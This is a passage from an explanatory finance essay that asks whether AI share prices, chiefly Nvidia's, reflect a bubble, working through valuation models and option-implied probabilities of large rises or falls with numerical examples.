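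An analyst who sees the $125 price and assumes a single growth rate would infer growth of 6.8%. Uncertainty also raises the average future payout, even though the average growth rate is unchanged. Over 30 years, the $4 payout grows to about $17 at a steady 5%, but to an average of about $24 across the two possible growth rates.

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) uses this effect to argue that technology shares were not necessarily overpriced at their peak in March 2000. In its simplest example, a share costs 50 times its dividend and investors require a 20% return. If investors know the dividend growth rate, it has to be 18% to justify that price. If growth could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the average has to be only 13.06%.

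That example relies heavily on extreme outcomes. The highest growth rate in the range is about 19.99%, just below the discount rate, and at that growth rate the formula gives a price thousands of times the dividend. About 60% of the share's value comes from growth rates in the top percentage point of the range, which have only a 7% chance of occurring.

Pástor and Veronesi's full model avoids this problem by letting competition eventually remove a company's extra profits. In that model, the uncertainty needed to explain Nasdaq prices would also produce share-price swings close to those that occurred, which is evidence for the model. They note that uncertainty matters most when the equity premium is low, as it is now. In the two-outcome example, raising the required return to 12% would cut the effect of uncertainty from 56% to about 23%.

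*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) points out that if uncertainty is keeping AI share prices high, they should fall relative to earnings as investors learn how important AI will be. Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio has fallen from 23 to 13 in a year, which fits this prediction, but investors might also be paying less per dollar of profit because they expect profits to fall.

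### When a technology's risk spreads

Pástor and Veronesi proposed a different mechanism in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). A new technology is at first too small to affect the whole economy, so investors who own many different stocks don't demand extra return for the risk that it fails. As wide adoption becomes more likely, the technology's success or failure starts to affect everyone's wealth, so investors demand a higher return.

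Good news can then lower the price. Suppose a share has a $4 payout, expected growth of 5% and a required return of 9%, so it is worth $100. If good news raises expected growth to 6% but also makes adoption so likely that the required return rises to 11%, the share falls to $80. In hindsight, the rise and fall would look like a bubble, even though investors had priced the share correctly.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute this result. They ran the original paper's code and found that, with its main settings, prices fall only if the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date. Close to that date, a little good news can change the outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately, so risk jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, risk rises gradually and share prices keep climbing.

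Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the mechanism's distinctive sign, a fall in prices while expected profits are still rising. They didn't find it in the dot-com crash, when profits also fell sharply, or in AI shares up to March 2026. Nvidia later came closer to this pattern when its shares fell in late 2026 even though it had raised its growth forecast. But its accounting problems and the turmoil over its chief executive are simpler explanations.

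### Disagreement and resale

Prices can also exceed investors' average estimate of what the profits are worth. Optimists can set the price of a listed share, as they can in a private funding round, if pessimists can't easily sell it short. Suppose half of investors value a share at $140 and half at $60. If the optimists have enough money to buy every share and the pessimists can't short the share, the price can reach $140.

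The chance to resell a share can raise its price even when all investors agree today on what its profits are worth. Suppose they all value those profits at $100, but know that next year half of them will value the share at $120 and half at $80. They don't know which half they will be in. An owner can then sell to the optimists for $120, so with no interest and no short selling, the share is worth buying for $120 now.

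A bubble can also survive without disagreement if buyers expect it to keep growing. If they require a 10% return and there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble bursts completely, it has to grow by 37.5% in every year it survives.

Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argued in April that the AI bubble had peaked. Storm reports that the Dow Jones index fell on February 23 after Citrini Research published a fictional scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment and a financial crisis by 2028. AI executives had already predicted most of what the scenario described, so the fall suggests that some prices rested on fragile beliefs. But part of Storm's argument depends on claims about AI's limits that newer models have disproved. Storm also reports that Nvidia's price-earnings ratio had already fallen to its pre-ChatGPT level, so any bubble in Nvidia would have to be in its earnings.

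*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes combining valuations, statistical tests of price patterns, measures of hype and checks on whether investment pays for itself, but it runs no new tests. It concludes from existing evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". It argues that the danger is greater in private AI developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres than in the leading chipmakers.

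Statistical tests for bubbles can't establish on their own whether investors are being irrational. The SADF and GSADF tests check for periods when a price rises faster the higher it gets, but profits can grow explosively too. A share price that kept pace with Anthropic's revenue over the past year would look like a bubble. The LPPL test checks for accelerating growth with increasingly rapid swings, and has the same limitation. Its results can also change with the dates included. Testing the ratio of price to revenue helps, but that ratio can also rise because margins improve or investors require a lower return.

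Past booms don't provide a clear rule either. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites research finding that sharp rises in an industry's share prices made a crash more likely but did not reliably predict low average returns.

Speculation seems a better explanation for high share prices at private or newly listed companies than at Nvidia, whose shares are easy to sell short. Pástor and Veronesi objected more broadly that earlier work on short-selling limits had not shown that their effect was large enough to explain Nasdaq prices during the dot-com boom, or why those prices were so volatile.

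### The effect on implied revenue

If investors value AI shares as insurance, a reverse DCF with an ordinary discount rate overstates the profits they expect. The next table repeats the December 2026 calculation for Nvidia at three required returns, with a 56% margin and 4% growth after 2031. The exit multiple changes with the required return.

| Required return | Exit multiple | Revenue needed in 2031 |
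|---|---|---|
| 7% | 32 | about $230bn |
| 10% | 16 | about $530bn |
| 13% | 11 | about $910bn |

If investors require a 7% return, Nvidia's price is consistent with revenue falling to half its current pace. An analyst who assumed they required 10% would infer more than twice the revenue they expected.

Speculation raises the implied revenue more directly. If investors think the profits are worth $100 a share but pay $120 because they expect to resell, the revenue implied by the price is 20% too high, assuming the company makes no payouts along the way.

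If the discount rate is right, uncertain growth does not distort the average profit implied by a reverse DCF. It inflates the result only when an analyst solves for a single growth rate, as in the $125 example.

The method can also understate expected profits, because AI shares may be riskier than ordinary ones. Borri and colleagues cite evidence that the shares of companies that invest more in AI tend to move more strongly with the stock market. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (2022), disruption makes the shares of existing listed companies riskier, and in Wachter and Wachter's model, a larger AI sector raises the equity premium. If these risks lead investors to require a 13% return from Nvidia, its price implies revenue of about $910 billion in 2031, almost twice the current pace. This case fits the evidence on market risk better than the insurance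 case, although fear of displacement could still offset some of the extra return investors demand.

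## Probabilities read from option prices

The revenue implied by a share price is an average across possible outcomes. A company that is almost certain to do fairly well can have the same share price as one with a small chance of enormous success. Option prices help tell the two apart, because different options on the same share pay off under different outcomes.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. If a share is at $150 on the expiry date, a call with a strike of $100 is worth $50, a call with a strike of $200 is worth nothing, and a put with a strike of $200 is worth $50. If the share is at $150 before the expiry date, the price of the $200 call depends both on how likely the share is to finish above $200 and on how far above $200 it might go.

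### From two calls to a probability

Combining two calls removes the second effect. Suppose an investor buys a call with a strike of $100 and sells one with a strike of $101. If the share finishes below $100, both calls are worthless. If it finishes above $101, the first call is worth exactly $1 more than the second, however high the share goes. The pair works almost like the earlier ticket that paid $1 if AI succeeded, so its price gives the risk-neutral probability that the share finishes above about $100. For strikes K and K + h,

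P(finish above K) ≈ e^(rT) × [C(K) − C(K + h)] / h

C(K) is the price of a call with strike K, r is the safe interest rate and T is the number of years to expiry. The factor e^(rT) is what $1 in a safe investment grows to by expiry. The formula includes it because the investor pays today and collects later.

If the strikes are far apart, the result is an average over the gap. In November 2026 a trader bought 52,000 Nvidia call contracts with a strike of $195 and sold as many at $245, all expiring in February, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Trader Buys $57 Million in Calls in Bullish February Spread* (2026). Each contract covers 100 shares, so the calls the trader bought for $57 million cost about $11 per share. The pair pays at most $50 per share. The risk-neutral probability that Nvidia would finish above a given price, averaged over prices from $195 to $245, was therefore at most about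 22%.

Adding a third call narrows the bet to a small range. Suppose interest rates are zero, and calls cost $12.00 at a strike of $95, $9.00 at $100 and $6.50 at $105. The first two prices imply a 60% chance that the share finishes above the high 90s, and the last two imply a 50% chance that it finishes above the low 100s. The difference, 10%, is the chance that it finishes close to $100. An investor can bet on this with a butterfly spread, buying one call at $95 and one at $105 and selling two at $100. The spread costs 50 cents and pays $5 if the share finishes at exactly $100. Morgan Stanley's *How Options Implied Probabilities Are Calculated* explains that the probability is the cost of the bet divided by its payoff.

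With strikes at every possible price, these differences become derivatives. The price of a call is its average payoff, discounted to today:

C(K) = e^(−rT) × ∫ (s − K) f(s) ds, over all s above K

Here f(s) is the risk-neutral density, the probability per dollar of share price around s. Raising the strike by a cent takes a cent from the payoff in every outcome above K and changes nothing in the others. The slope of the call price therefore depends only on the probability of finishing above K:

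P(finish above K) = −e^(rT) × ∂C/∂K

Differentiating once more gives the whole distribution:

f(K) = e^(rT) × ∂²C/∂K²

The economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger published this result in 1978. It requires no theory of how share prices move, but the probabilities it gives are still risk-neutral.

### Nvidia above $275

In mid-2024, soon after a ten-for-one split, Nvidia's shares traded near $124. Calls expiring on December 18, 2026 cost about $15.00 at a strike of $275 and $14.50 at $280. Buying the first call and selling the second therefore cost about 50 cents and would pay up to $5 at expiry, which implies a probability of about 10%. Adjusting for interest of 4.5% a year over about two and a half years raises this to a risk-neutral probability of roughly 11% that the shares would finish above the high $270s, more than double their mid-2024 price.

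The quotes are too coarse to give a precise probability. If each price could be wrong by 10 cents, the true difference could be from 30 to 70 cents, and the probability from 7% to 16%. Few people trade options with such high strikes, so the last recorded trades at $275 and $280 may also have happened at different times, when the share price was different. Using strikes further apart would reduce the effect of these errors, but would give an average over a wider range.

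The $275 call expires in two weeks. Nvidia's highest close so far was $239.24, on October 6, 2026, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). On December 4 the shares fell 7.81% (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). Earlier that day they had been down 9.14% at $136.81 (每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026)), so they must have closed at about $138.80. They would have to roughly double by expiry for the call to pay anything.

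This doesn't show that 10% was too high, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. Suppose someone in 2024 thought the true chance was equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The shares would have a 90% chance of finishing below $275 in the first case and a 70% chance in the second, so this outcome should raise that person's confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to 56%. A proper test needs many options on many shares and dates, and must allow for the difference between risk-neutral and real-world probabilities.

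### Turning scattered quotes into a curve

Applying the second-derivative formula directly to market prices rarely works. If a $285 call had traded at $13.80 in the Nvidia example, the drop in price from the $280 call to the $285 call would have been 70 cents, more than the 50-cent drop before it. The formula would then give a negative probability of finishing near $280, which is impossible, so at least one of the prices must be out of date or wrong.

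Analysts therefore fit a smooth curve first. They usually fit it to implied volatilities instead of prices, because option prices on one share can range from cents to a hundred dollars while the volatilities differ much less. An option's implied volatility is the size of future price swings that makes a standard formula match its market price. The usual formula, Black-Scholes, gives the price of a call as

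C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, σ is the yearly volatility, and N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The formula omits dividends. Black-Scholes assumes that volatility is constant, so if it were exactly right, every strike would have the same implied volatility. In practice, implied volatility varies by strike, and analysts use the formula only to convert prices to volatilities and back.

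The Minneapolis Fed's *Methodology for Estimating Market Probability Density Functions* describes the procedure for options on the S&P 500 index in September 2010. The bank's staff collected closing prices over five days and kept only options that had traded, which left 120 observations at 35 strikes from 400 to 1,450. They converted every put price into the equivalent call price and calculated each option's implied volatility, then kept the latest price at each strike. They fitted a smooth curve through the volatilities, read several hundred points off it and turned these back into call prices. The second derivative of those prices with respect to the strike price, adjusted for interest, is the probability density.

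The conversion from puts to calls relies on put-call parity. Without dividends or early exercise, owning a call and selling a put with the same strike has the same result as owning the share and owing the strike, so

C − P = S − K × e^(−rT)

where P is the price of the put. Although parity makes puts and calls equivalent in theory, one of them usually gives a much better estimate. When both are available, the Minneapolis Fed prefers puts for strikes below the current price and calls for strikes above it.

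When a call's strike is far below the share price, a small error in the call's price can greatly change the crash probability inferred from it. In January 2026, with Nvidia shares at $184.94, a call with a strike of $100 and 340 days to run cost $92.90, according to Entropic Thoughts' *Nvidia Stock Crash Prediction*. At a 4% interest rate, put-call parity implies a price of about $4.30 for the matching put, and Black-Scholes then gives a 19% risk-neutral chance that the shares finish below $100. If the call had cost $2 less, a change of about 2%, the put would be worth only $2.30 and the probability would be 12%. The estimate is this sensitive because about $85 of the call's price is what its holder could gain by exercising immediately, and only part of the rest reflects the risk of a crash.

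Thin trading makes such errors common. Xie and Liu (2026) point out in *SOTA* that a single share can have thousands of option contracts, many of which rarely trade. Even some large markets have few usable prices. The Minneapolis Fed found that options on one-month oil futures traded at an average of only eight strikes in July 2010.

### Beyond the last strike

The curve has to continue beyond the highest and lowest traded strikes, and no option price shows its shape there. The Minneapolis Fed extends the last segment at each end. Other analysts attach a tail with a standard mathematical shape, chosen to join the rest of the distribution smoothly. *Beyond Carr–Madan* (2026) instead approximates the payoff being studied with a portfolio of traded options, over a range of share prices that the researcher chooses based on prior beliefs.

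These assumptions matter a great deal for AI, because the most extreme success would put the share price far above the highest strike with a usable option price. In the 2024 example, that strike was $280. After adding interest, the price of the $280 call implied an average payoff of about $16.20 at expiry. Since the shares had an 11% chance of finishing above $280, their average price in those cases had to be about $425, or $145 above the strike.

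That average could come from a finish of exactly $425 in every such case, or from a finish of $370 in 19 cases out of 20 and $1,470 in the other. At $1,470 a share, Nvidia would be worth about $36 trillion. Both distributions fit the two call prices, but the chance of Nvidia finishing at that price is zero under the first and about 0.6% under the second.

The price of the $280 call sets an upper limit on the risk-neutral probability that the shares finish at $1,470. The call would pay $1,190 in that case, so if the probability were above about 1.4%, the call would have cost more than it did. This limit is fairly reliable if the quote is good, but any specific estimate between zero and 1.4% comes from the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

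### Early exercise, barriers and delta

The Breeden-Litzenberger result applies to options that can be exercised only at expiry, such as the main options on the S&P 500. Holders of options on individual US shares can exercise them at any time. This makes little difference for calls unless the company is about to pay a large dividend, because a holder who exercises early pays the strike sooner and loses the option's protection against a fall in the share price.

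The right to exercise early can matter more for puts than for calls. If a share falls to $1, the holder of a put with a strike of $100 can collect $99 immediately. Waiting a year could add at most $1 and would cost about $5 in interest at a 5% rate. This right makes the put more valuable, so an analyst who ignores it will overstate the probability of a fall.

A binomial tree handles this problem. Entropic Thoughts uses one in which the share price either rises by a factor of e^σ or falls by a factor of e^(−σ) each day, where σ is now the daily volatility. The calculation starts on the expiry date, when the option's value is known, and works backwards. At each point the option is worth whichever is greater, its value if exercised now or its average value the next day, discounted for one day's interest. The average gives a rise the weight

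(e^r − e^(−σ)) / (e^σ − e^(−σ))

with r as the daily interest rate. This weight is the risk-neutral probability of a rise, and with a daily volatility of 4% it is 49.1%. In one example, a call with a strike of $180 has a day left and the share is at $199. Exercising it is worth $19.01 and holding it is worth $19.03, so the holder should wait. By trying different volatilities until the tree reproduces the market price, an analyst can find the implied volatility and then calculate what the option would cost without early exercise.

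Entropic Thoughts estimated the chance that Nvidia would close below $100 on at least one day in 2026. This is higher than the chance of finishing below $100, because the shares can fall and then recover. Its simulation gave 24%, which it reduced to about 10% as a guess at the real-world probability. However, the inputs it lists should give about 34% for touching $100 at some point and about 19% for finishing below it. A forecast can be compared with an option-implied probability only if both refer to the same event.

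Traders often use an option's delta as a quick estimate of the probability that it will pay off. Delta is the change in the option's price when the share price rises by $1. In the Black-Scholes model, a call's delta is N(d₁), while the risk-neutral probability of finishing above the strike is N(d₂). The difference is small for options near expiry but can be large for long-dated options on volatile shares.

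The $275 Nvidia call in 2024 had an implied volatility of about 52% and a delta of 33%, three times the 11% probability that the shares would finish above the strike. Delta is larger because it gives more weight to outcomes with a very high share price. In those outcomes, an extra dollar on today's price grows into several dollars by expiry, all of which go to the holder of the call.

For puts, delta understates the probability of finishing in the money. In December 2025, with Nvidia at $170.94, a one-year put with a strike of $120 cost about $7.70, according to Trefis' *Earn 10% While You Wait for NVDA on Sale* (2025). Its implied volatility was about 48%. Its delta, ignoring the minus sign, was 15%, but the probability of finishing below $120 was about 28%. An investor who relied on delta would have underestimated the risk of a crash in 2025 by almost half and overestimated the chance of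 a boom in 2024.

### The chance of doubling or halving

The same formulas give rough probabilities for the coming year. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Options Chain & Prices* (2025) shows that Nvidia options expiring on December 17, 2027 were already trading in August 2025, when they were the longest available. The table shows the estimated chance that Nvidia and the S&P 500 will finish that day at double or half their closing levels of December 4, 2026. The estimates use the two-year Treasury yield of 4.8%, reported by Xinhua, as the interest rate.

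The volatilities come from other options, so the results are only approximate. Nvidia's 48% comes from the put in December 2025. The 55% comes from a call with a $185 strike and five weeks left, for which buyers offered $4.10 on November 13, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Covered-Call Proposal Offers Potential $410 Premium* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned, which may have raised short-term volatility more than long-term. For the S&P 500, the 13% is close to what Options Analysis Suite's *S&P 500 Index (SPX) Probability Analysis* gave in July 2026 for options with strikes near the index. The 30% is an assumption, included because options with strikes far below the index usually have much higher implied volatilities.

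| | Volatility | Chance of doubling | Chance of halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 48% | 6% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 55% | 8% | 15% |
| S&P 500 | 13% | less than 1 in a million | less than 1 in a million |
| S&P 500 | 30% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

In both rows, Nvidia's share price is more likely to halve than to double, but this doesn't mean that investors are pessimistic. Risk-neutral probabilities always make the average return on a share equal to the safe interest rate. Doubling adds $139 to the share price and halving removes only $69, so the two would raise the average if they were equally likely. With volatility as high as Nvidia's, the formula offsets this by making halving more likely.

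Volatility measured near today's price is a poor guide to extreme outcomes. For the S&P 500, it implies an implausibly low chance, below one in a million, that the index will halve in a year. A good estimate would need prices for options with strikes near 3,650 and 14,600, half and double the current level. The 14,600 strike is so far from the current price that the tail assumption would probably determine the answer. The Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* instead gives the chance of a 20% rise or fall in the index, because more options trade at those levels, which are much closer to the current price.

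These probabilities are also about share prices, which can halve without any bad news about AI. Nvidia's fell 48% from its October high to a low of $124.50 in November (*Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026)), partly because of the scandal around its chief executive. Option prices can still reflect expectations about AI's distant future, even though the options expire much sooner. If investors became convinced in 2027 that AI would earn huge profits in the 2030s, Nvidia's shares could double before the options expired.

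### What index options add

Options on single shares show how far each share might move, but not whether the shares will move together. Index options help with this, because an index barely moves when some of its shares rise and others fall. If every pair of shares has the same correlation ρ, then

Index variance = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + ρ × Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼ

where wᵢ is each share's weight in the index, σᵢ is its volatility, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different shares, counted in both orders. Variance is volatility squared. Option prices supply all the volatilities, so an analyst can solve for ρ, which is called the implied correlation. For an index of many equal shares, it is roughly the square of the index's volatility divided by the shares' volatility. If the index has a volatility of 13% and a typical share has 35%, the implied correlation is about 14%.

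How closely AI stocks move with other stocks bears on whether investors expect AI to lift the whole economy or to move profits from some companies to others. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of an index and have a volatility of 40% as a group, while the rest have a volatility of 15%. The index's volatility then depends on how the two groups move together.

| Correlation between AI companies and the rest | Index volatility |
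|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 0 | 15.9% |
| −0.5 | 11.3% |

If AI's winners mostly take customers from other listed companies, the correlation between shares should be low or negative, and index options should be cheap compared with options on AI shares. Index options should cost more if AI's success would help nearly all companies. But the implied correlation also reflects interest rates, wars and recessions, which make shares move together. Investors also pay extra for index puts as protection against a market crash, which pushes the implied correlation above the correlation they expect.

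Options with high strikes give more direct evidence on the question. Suppose that the AI companies in the same index double in value. The index gains 65% if all the other companies rise by half, 30% if they don't change, and only 9% if they fall by 30%. Now suppose that option prices imply a 10% risk-neutral probability that the AI companies double, but only a 1% probability that the index gains more than 50%. Then at most a tenth of the risk-neutral probability that the AI companies double can come from a boom that also raises the other companies' shares by half.

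Investors could still believe that a broad economic boom is more likely than option prices imply if an extra dollar would matter little to them in a boom, or if higher interest rates would keep the index from gaining 50%.

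## From option-implied probabilities to what investors believe

The estimates above give Nvidia's shares a risk-neutral chance of 6% to 8% of doubling by December 2027 and of 10% to 15% of halving, but investors may actually assign quite different probabilities. *The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2015) describes the same problem for the whole market. Options on the S&P 500 imply a higher chance of a 25% fall within a month than past returns do. Investors may expect more crashes than have happened in the past, or they may be willing to pay a lot for protection. To find out which, an analyst has to make assumptions about them.

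### Weighting outcomes by wealth

The simplest method assumes that investors' wealth rises and falls with a share index. An extra dollar then matters less to them when the index is high, so they pay less for a bet that wins in that case. Bliss and Panigirtzoglou (2001), in *Option-Implied Risk Aversion Estimates*, reverse this effect by dividing each risk-neutral probability by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. If investors have a constant risk-aversion coefficient γ, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to S^(−γ), where S is the final index level. The real-world density is therefore

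p(S) = f(S) × S^γ / ∫ f(x) x^γ dx

where f is the risk-neutral density.

Suppose an index stands at 1 today, the interest rate is zero, and option prices imply three possible levels in a year: 0.7 with a risk-neutral probability of 22.5%, 1.05 with 74.5%, and 2.0 with 3%. If γ is 2, the weight on doubling is 3% × 2² = 12%. The other two weights are 22.5% × 0.7² = 11.0% and 74.5% × 1.05² = 82.1%. The three weights add up to 105.2%, so the chance of doubling is 12% / 105.2% = 11.4%, almost four times the risk-neutral figure.

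| γ | Index falls 30% | Index rises 5% | Index doubles | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 22.5% | 74.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 78.2% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 78.1% | 11.4% | 12% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 35% |

The answer depends heavily on γ, and Ross notes that published estimates range from two or three to 500. The last column helps to rule out some of these. With a γ of 4, investors would have to expect the index to return 35% in a year, which few people would believe, so 4 is too high for these option prices. Damodaran's estimates of the equity premium, from 3.6% to 5.8%, fit a γ of about 1, which puts the chance of doubling at about 6%.

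Bliss and Panigirtzoglou instead chose the γ that produced the best forecasts of the S&P 500 and the British FTSE 100, using options that expired between 1983 and 2001. If a set of forecasts is right, the index should finish in each tenth of the predicted distribution one time in ten. The risk-neutral distributions failed this test. After the adjustment, most of the forecasts were consistent with what happened. But these forecasts covered only one to six weeks, and the best γ was generally lower at longer horizons. Applying a γ from that study to options that expire in two years would be risky.

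### When AI makes investors poorer

The formula assumes that people are rich when the index is high. AI could break that link by raising share prices while reducing the value of people's skills or private businesses. In Chen's model of the singularity, for instance, a typical household consumes 25% less after AI succeeds.

Suppose the index doubles in the example above, but investors end up 25% poorer. With γ at 2, the weight on doubling is 3% × 0.75² = 1.7% instead of 12%. The real-world chance of doubling falls to 1.8%, below the risk-neutral 3%. The correction lowers the probability instead of raising it whenever a doubling of the index would leave investors more than about 2% poorer than today.

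So the same option prices and γ are consistent with either an 11.4% or a 1.8% chance of doubling. Since wealthy households own most shares, the higher figure seems closer to the beliefs of the people who set prices. But the gap is a reason not to use a formula designed for ordinary market risk to convert the option-implied probability of an AI boom into investors' beliefs.

### Converting probabilities for a single share

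Most investors have only a small part of their wealth in Nvidia, so the formula should reflect their total wealth when Nvidia doubles or halves, not Nvidia's own price. *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile* (Martin and Shi, 2025) therefore weights each outcome for a share by the return on the whole market in that outcome, raised to the power γ.

The next table applies this to Nvidia, assuming a γ of 2, a risk-neutral market volatility of 20% and no interest.

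| Market return in the same outcome | Chance that Nvidia doubles | Chance that Nvidia halves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral estimate | 6–8% | 10–15% |
| +20% | 8–11% | 14–21% |
| 0% | 6–8% | 10–14% |
| −20% | 4–5% | 6–9% |

If Nvidia tends to double in good markets and halve in bad ones, its real-world chance of doubling is 8% to 11% and its chance of halving is 6% to 9%. Investors could then think Nvidia is more likely to double than to halve, even though the risk-neutral probability of halving is higher.

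Option prices don't show which row applies. Options on Nvidia and options on the index give probabilities for each separately, but an analyst would need the probability of every combination of the two. Martin and Shi instead calculate the lowest and highest crash probabilities that fit both sets of prices. Suppose a share and the market each have a 5% risk-neutral chance of crashing, and a market crash means a 30% fall. With a γ of 2, the share's real-world chance of crashing is 2.4% if the two always crash together and 5.1% if they never do.

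In *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, Martin and Shi argue that the lower bound should be close to the true probability of a crash, and find that it predicts crashes well. They also report that risk-neutral probabilities are much too high during crises. The lower bound seems reasonable for Nvidia because the company makes up a large part of the index, and a collapse in AI spending would also hurt many other large companies.

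### Expected returns from option prices

Option prices can also show what return investors must expect, which helps in choosing a discount rate. Martin (2016), in *What is the Expected Return on the Market?*, derives a lower bound:

E[R] − R_f ≥ var*(R) / R_f

R is one plus the market's return, R_f is one plus the safe interest rate, and var* is the risk-neutral variance of the market's return. An analyst can calculate this variance by adding up the prices of puts with strikes below the market's expected level and calls with strikes above it. The bound is an equality for an investor with a γ of 1 who keeps all their wealth in the market. In the three-outcome example, the risk-neutral variance is 5.2%, which equals the expected return in the row for a γ of 1.

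Between 1996 and 2012 the bound averaged about 5% a year, close to standard estimates of the equity premium. It also varied far more than those estimates do, ranging from 1.2% to 21.5% for returns over the following year. The S&P 500's volatility of 13% in July 2026 gives a bound of about 1.8%. This is probably somewhat too low, because it leaves out the higher volatilities of options with low strikes.

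The bound requires that the market does badly when investors most need money. Martin notes that this condition fails for assets such as gold, which people buy as protection. The bound applies to investors with other wealth only if that wealth tends to rise with the market, so it could fail for people whose jobs AI threatens.

The expectations the method implies may also differ from what investors say in surveys. Martin compared the option-based premium with four surveys and found negative correlations, from −0.37 to −0.53. When options implied high returns, the people surveyed tended to be unusually pessimistic. The method therefore describes the expectations of a rational investor who is content to hold the market, which many real investors do not share.

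Martin and Wagner (2019), in *What Is the Expected Return on a Stock?*, extend the approach to single shares:

(E[Rᵢ] − R_f) / R_f = market variance + ½ × (share's variance − average share's variance)

All three variances are risk-neutral. With volatilities of 13% for the market, 48% to 55% for Nvidia and an assumed 35% for the average share, the formula gives Nvidia an expected return of 12% to 16% over the next year, including 4.8% interest. If investors require that much for many years, the earlier estimate of about $910 billion for Nvidia's implied 2031 revenue, which assumed a 13% return, is more realistic than the one that assumed 10%.

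But the formula uses only variances, so it gives a high expected return to any volatile share, including one that investors value as insurance against AI. And Lu and Pyun (2025), in *Dissecting the return-predicting power of risk-neutral variance*, found two look-ahead biases in the evidence for the formula, meaning that the tests used information investors did not yet have.

### Ross's recovery theorem

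Ross tried to avoid choosing γ. His theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a complete set of prices determines both investors' beliefs and the value they place on a dollar in each outcome.

Suppose every year is either ordinary or a boom. In an ordinary year, a ticket that pays $1 if next year is ordinary costs 85.5 cents, and one that pays $1 if next year is a boom costs 7.6 cents. In a boom year, the same tickets cost 23.75 cents and 76 cents. The analyst needs to find how much investors discount for waiting and how much a dollar is worth in a boom relative to an ordinary year. The probabilities for next year must add up to 100% from either starting point, and only a waiting discount of 0.95 and a relative value of 0.8 satisfy both conditions. The real-world chance of moving from an ordinary year to a boom is therefore 0.076 / (0.95 × 0.8) = 10%, compared with a risk-neutral chance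 of 8.2%.

Nobody can observe what tickets would cost in a hypothetical boom year, so Ross estimates those prices from options with different expiry dates.

More fundamentally, the theorem requires the economy to keep returning to the same few states, with a dollar worth the same each time. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) shows that it gives the wrong probabilities when some shocks are permanent. The method then treats part of investors' caution about the long run as a belief about how likely each outcome is.

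A permanent gain from AI would cause this error. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that AI permanently raises everyone's consumption by 50%, and that consumption otherwise grows by 2%. With a γ of 2, the risk-neutral chance of the jump is 4.9%. Ross proves that when the interest rate is the same every year, as it is here, his method returns the risk-neutral probabilities, so it would put the chance of the jump at 4.9%, about half the true figure.

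The theorem has also done badly in practice. In *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, Jackwerth and Menner (2020) found that the probabilities it recovers from S&P 500 options don't fit later returns, but they could not reject the simpler method with a constant γ. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops the assumption that the economy behaves the same way every year, but it needs more expiry dates than there are possible states of the economy or unknowns in the formula for M. Many of the dates that matter for AI would be years after the last option expires.

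### When buyers overpay

All these methods assume that option prices reflect only beliefs and the value of a dollar. But some people buy cheap calls as they would lottery tickets, and large funds buy puts to protect their portfolios. Dealers usually sell them these options. A dealer who has sold a call can hedge by buying some of the shares and adjusting the amount as the price moves, but will still lose money if the price jumps overnight. When many customers want the same kind of option, dealers take on more of this risk and charge more for it.

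The conversion to real-world probabilities can magnify such a markup. In the three-outcome example, suppose one of the three percentage points on doubling comes from eager buyers and dealers' charges. Without that point, the real-world chance of doubling at a γ of 2 would be 7.7% instead of 11.4%, so a one-point error in the option-implied probability becomes an error of almost four points.

Crash protection can be expensive for similar reasons. Pederzoli finds in *Crash Risk in Individual Stocks* that investors have paid much more to insure single shares since the 2008–2009 financial crisis, while the extra cost of insuring the whole index stayed at its pre-crisis level. Pederzoli's explanation is that limits on short selling keep bad news out of share prices, which makes a sudden fall more likely.

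OptionMetrics, an options data company, found a similar split in October 2025. Short-dated protection on the ten largest US companies, mostly technology and AI firms, became more expensive while protection on the index barely changed. OptionMetrics read this as rising anxiety, though it could not tell whether investors were just hedging sensibly after large gains. It used five-day options with a delta of 30, which have very roughly a 30% chance of paying off, so their prices reflect the risk of an ordinary bad week more than the risk of an AI bubble collapsing.

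One way to check whether option prices contain real information is to see if they predict returns. Li and Wang (2026), in *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk*, tested this on 10,026 US shares and funds from 2015 to April 2026. One of their signals is the smirk, the implied volatility of puts with strikes below the share price minus that of calls with strikes near it. A large smirk means protection against a fall in the share price is expensive. From 2015 to 2019, a smirk 10 percentage points larger preceded returns 0.23% lower over the next month. From 2023 to 2026, the difference was only 0.06%, too small to distinguish from chance, and over three months a large smirk preceded higher returns.

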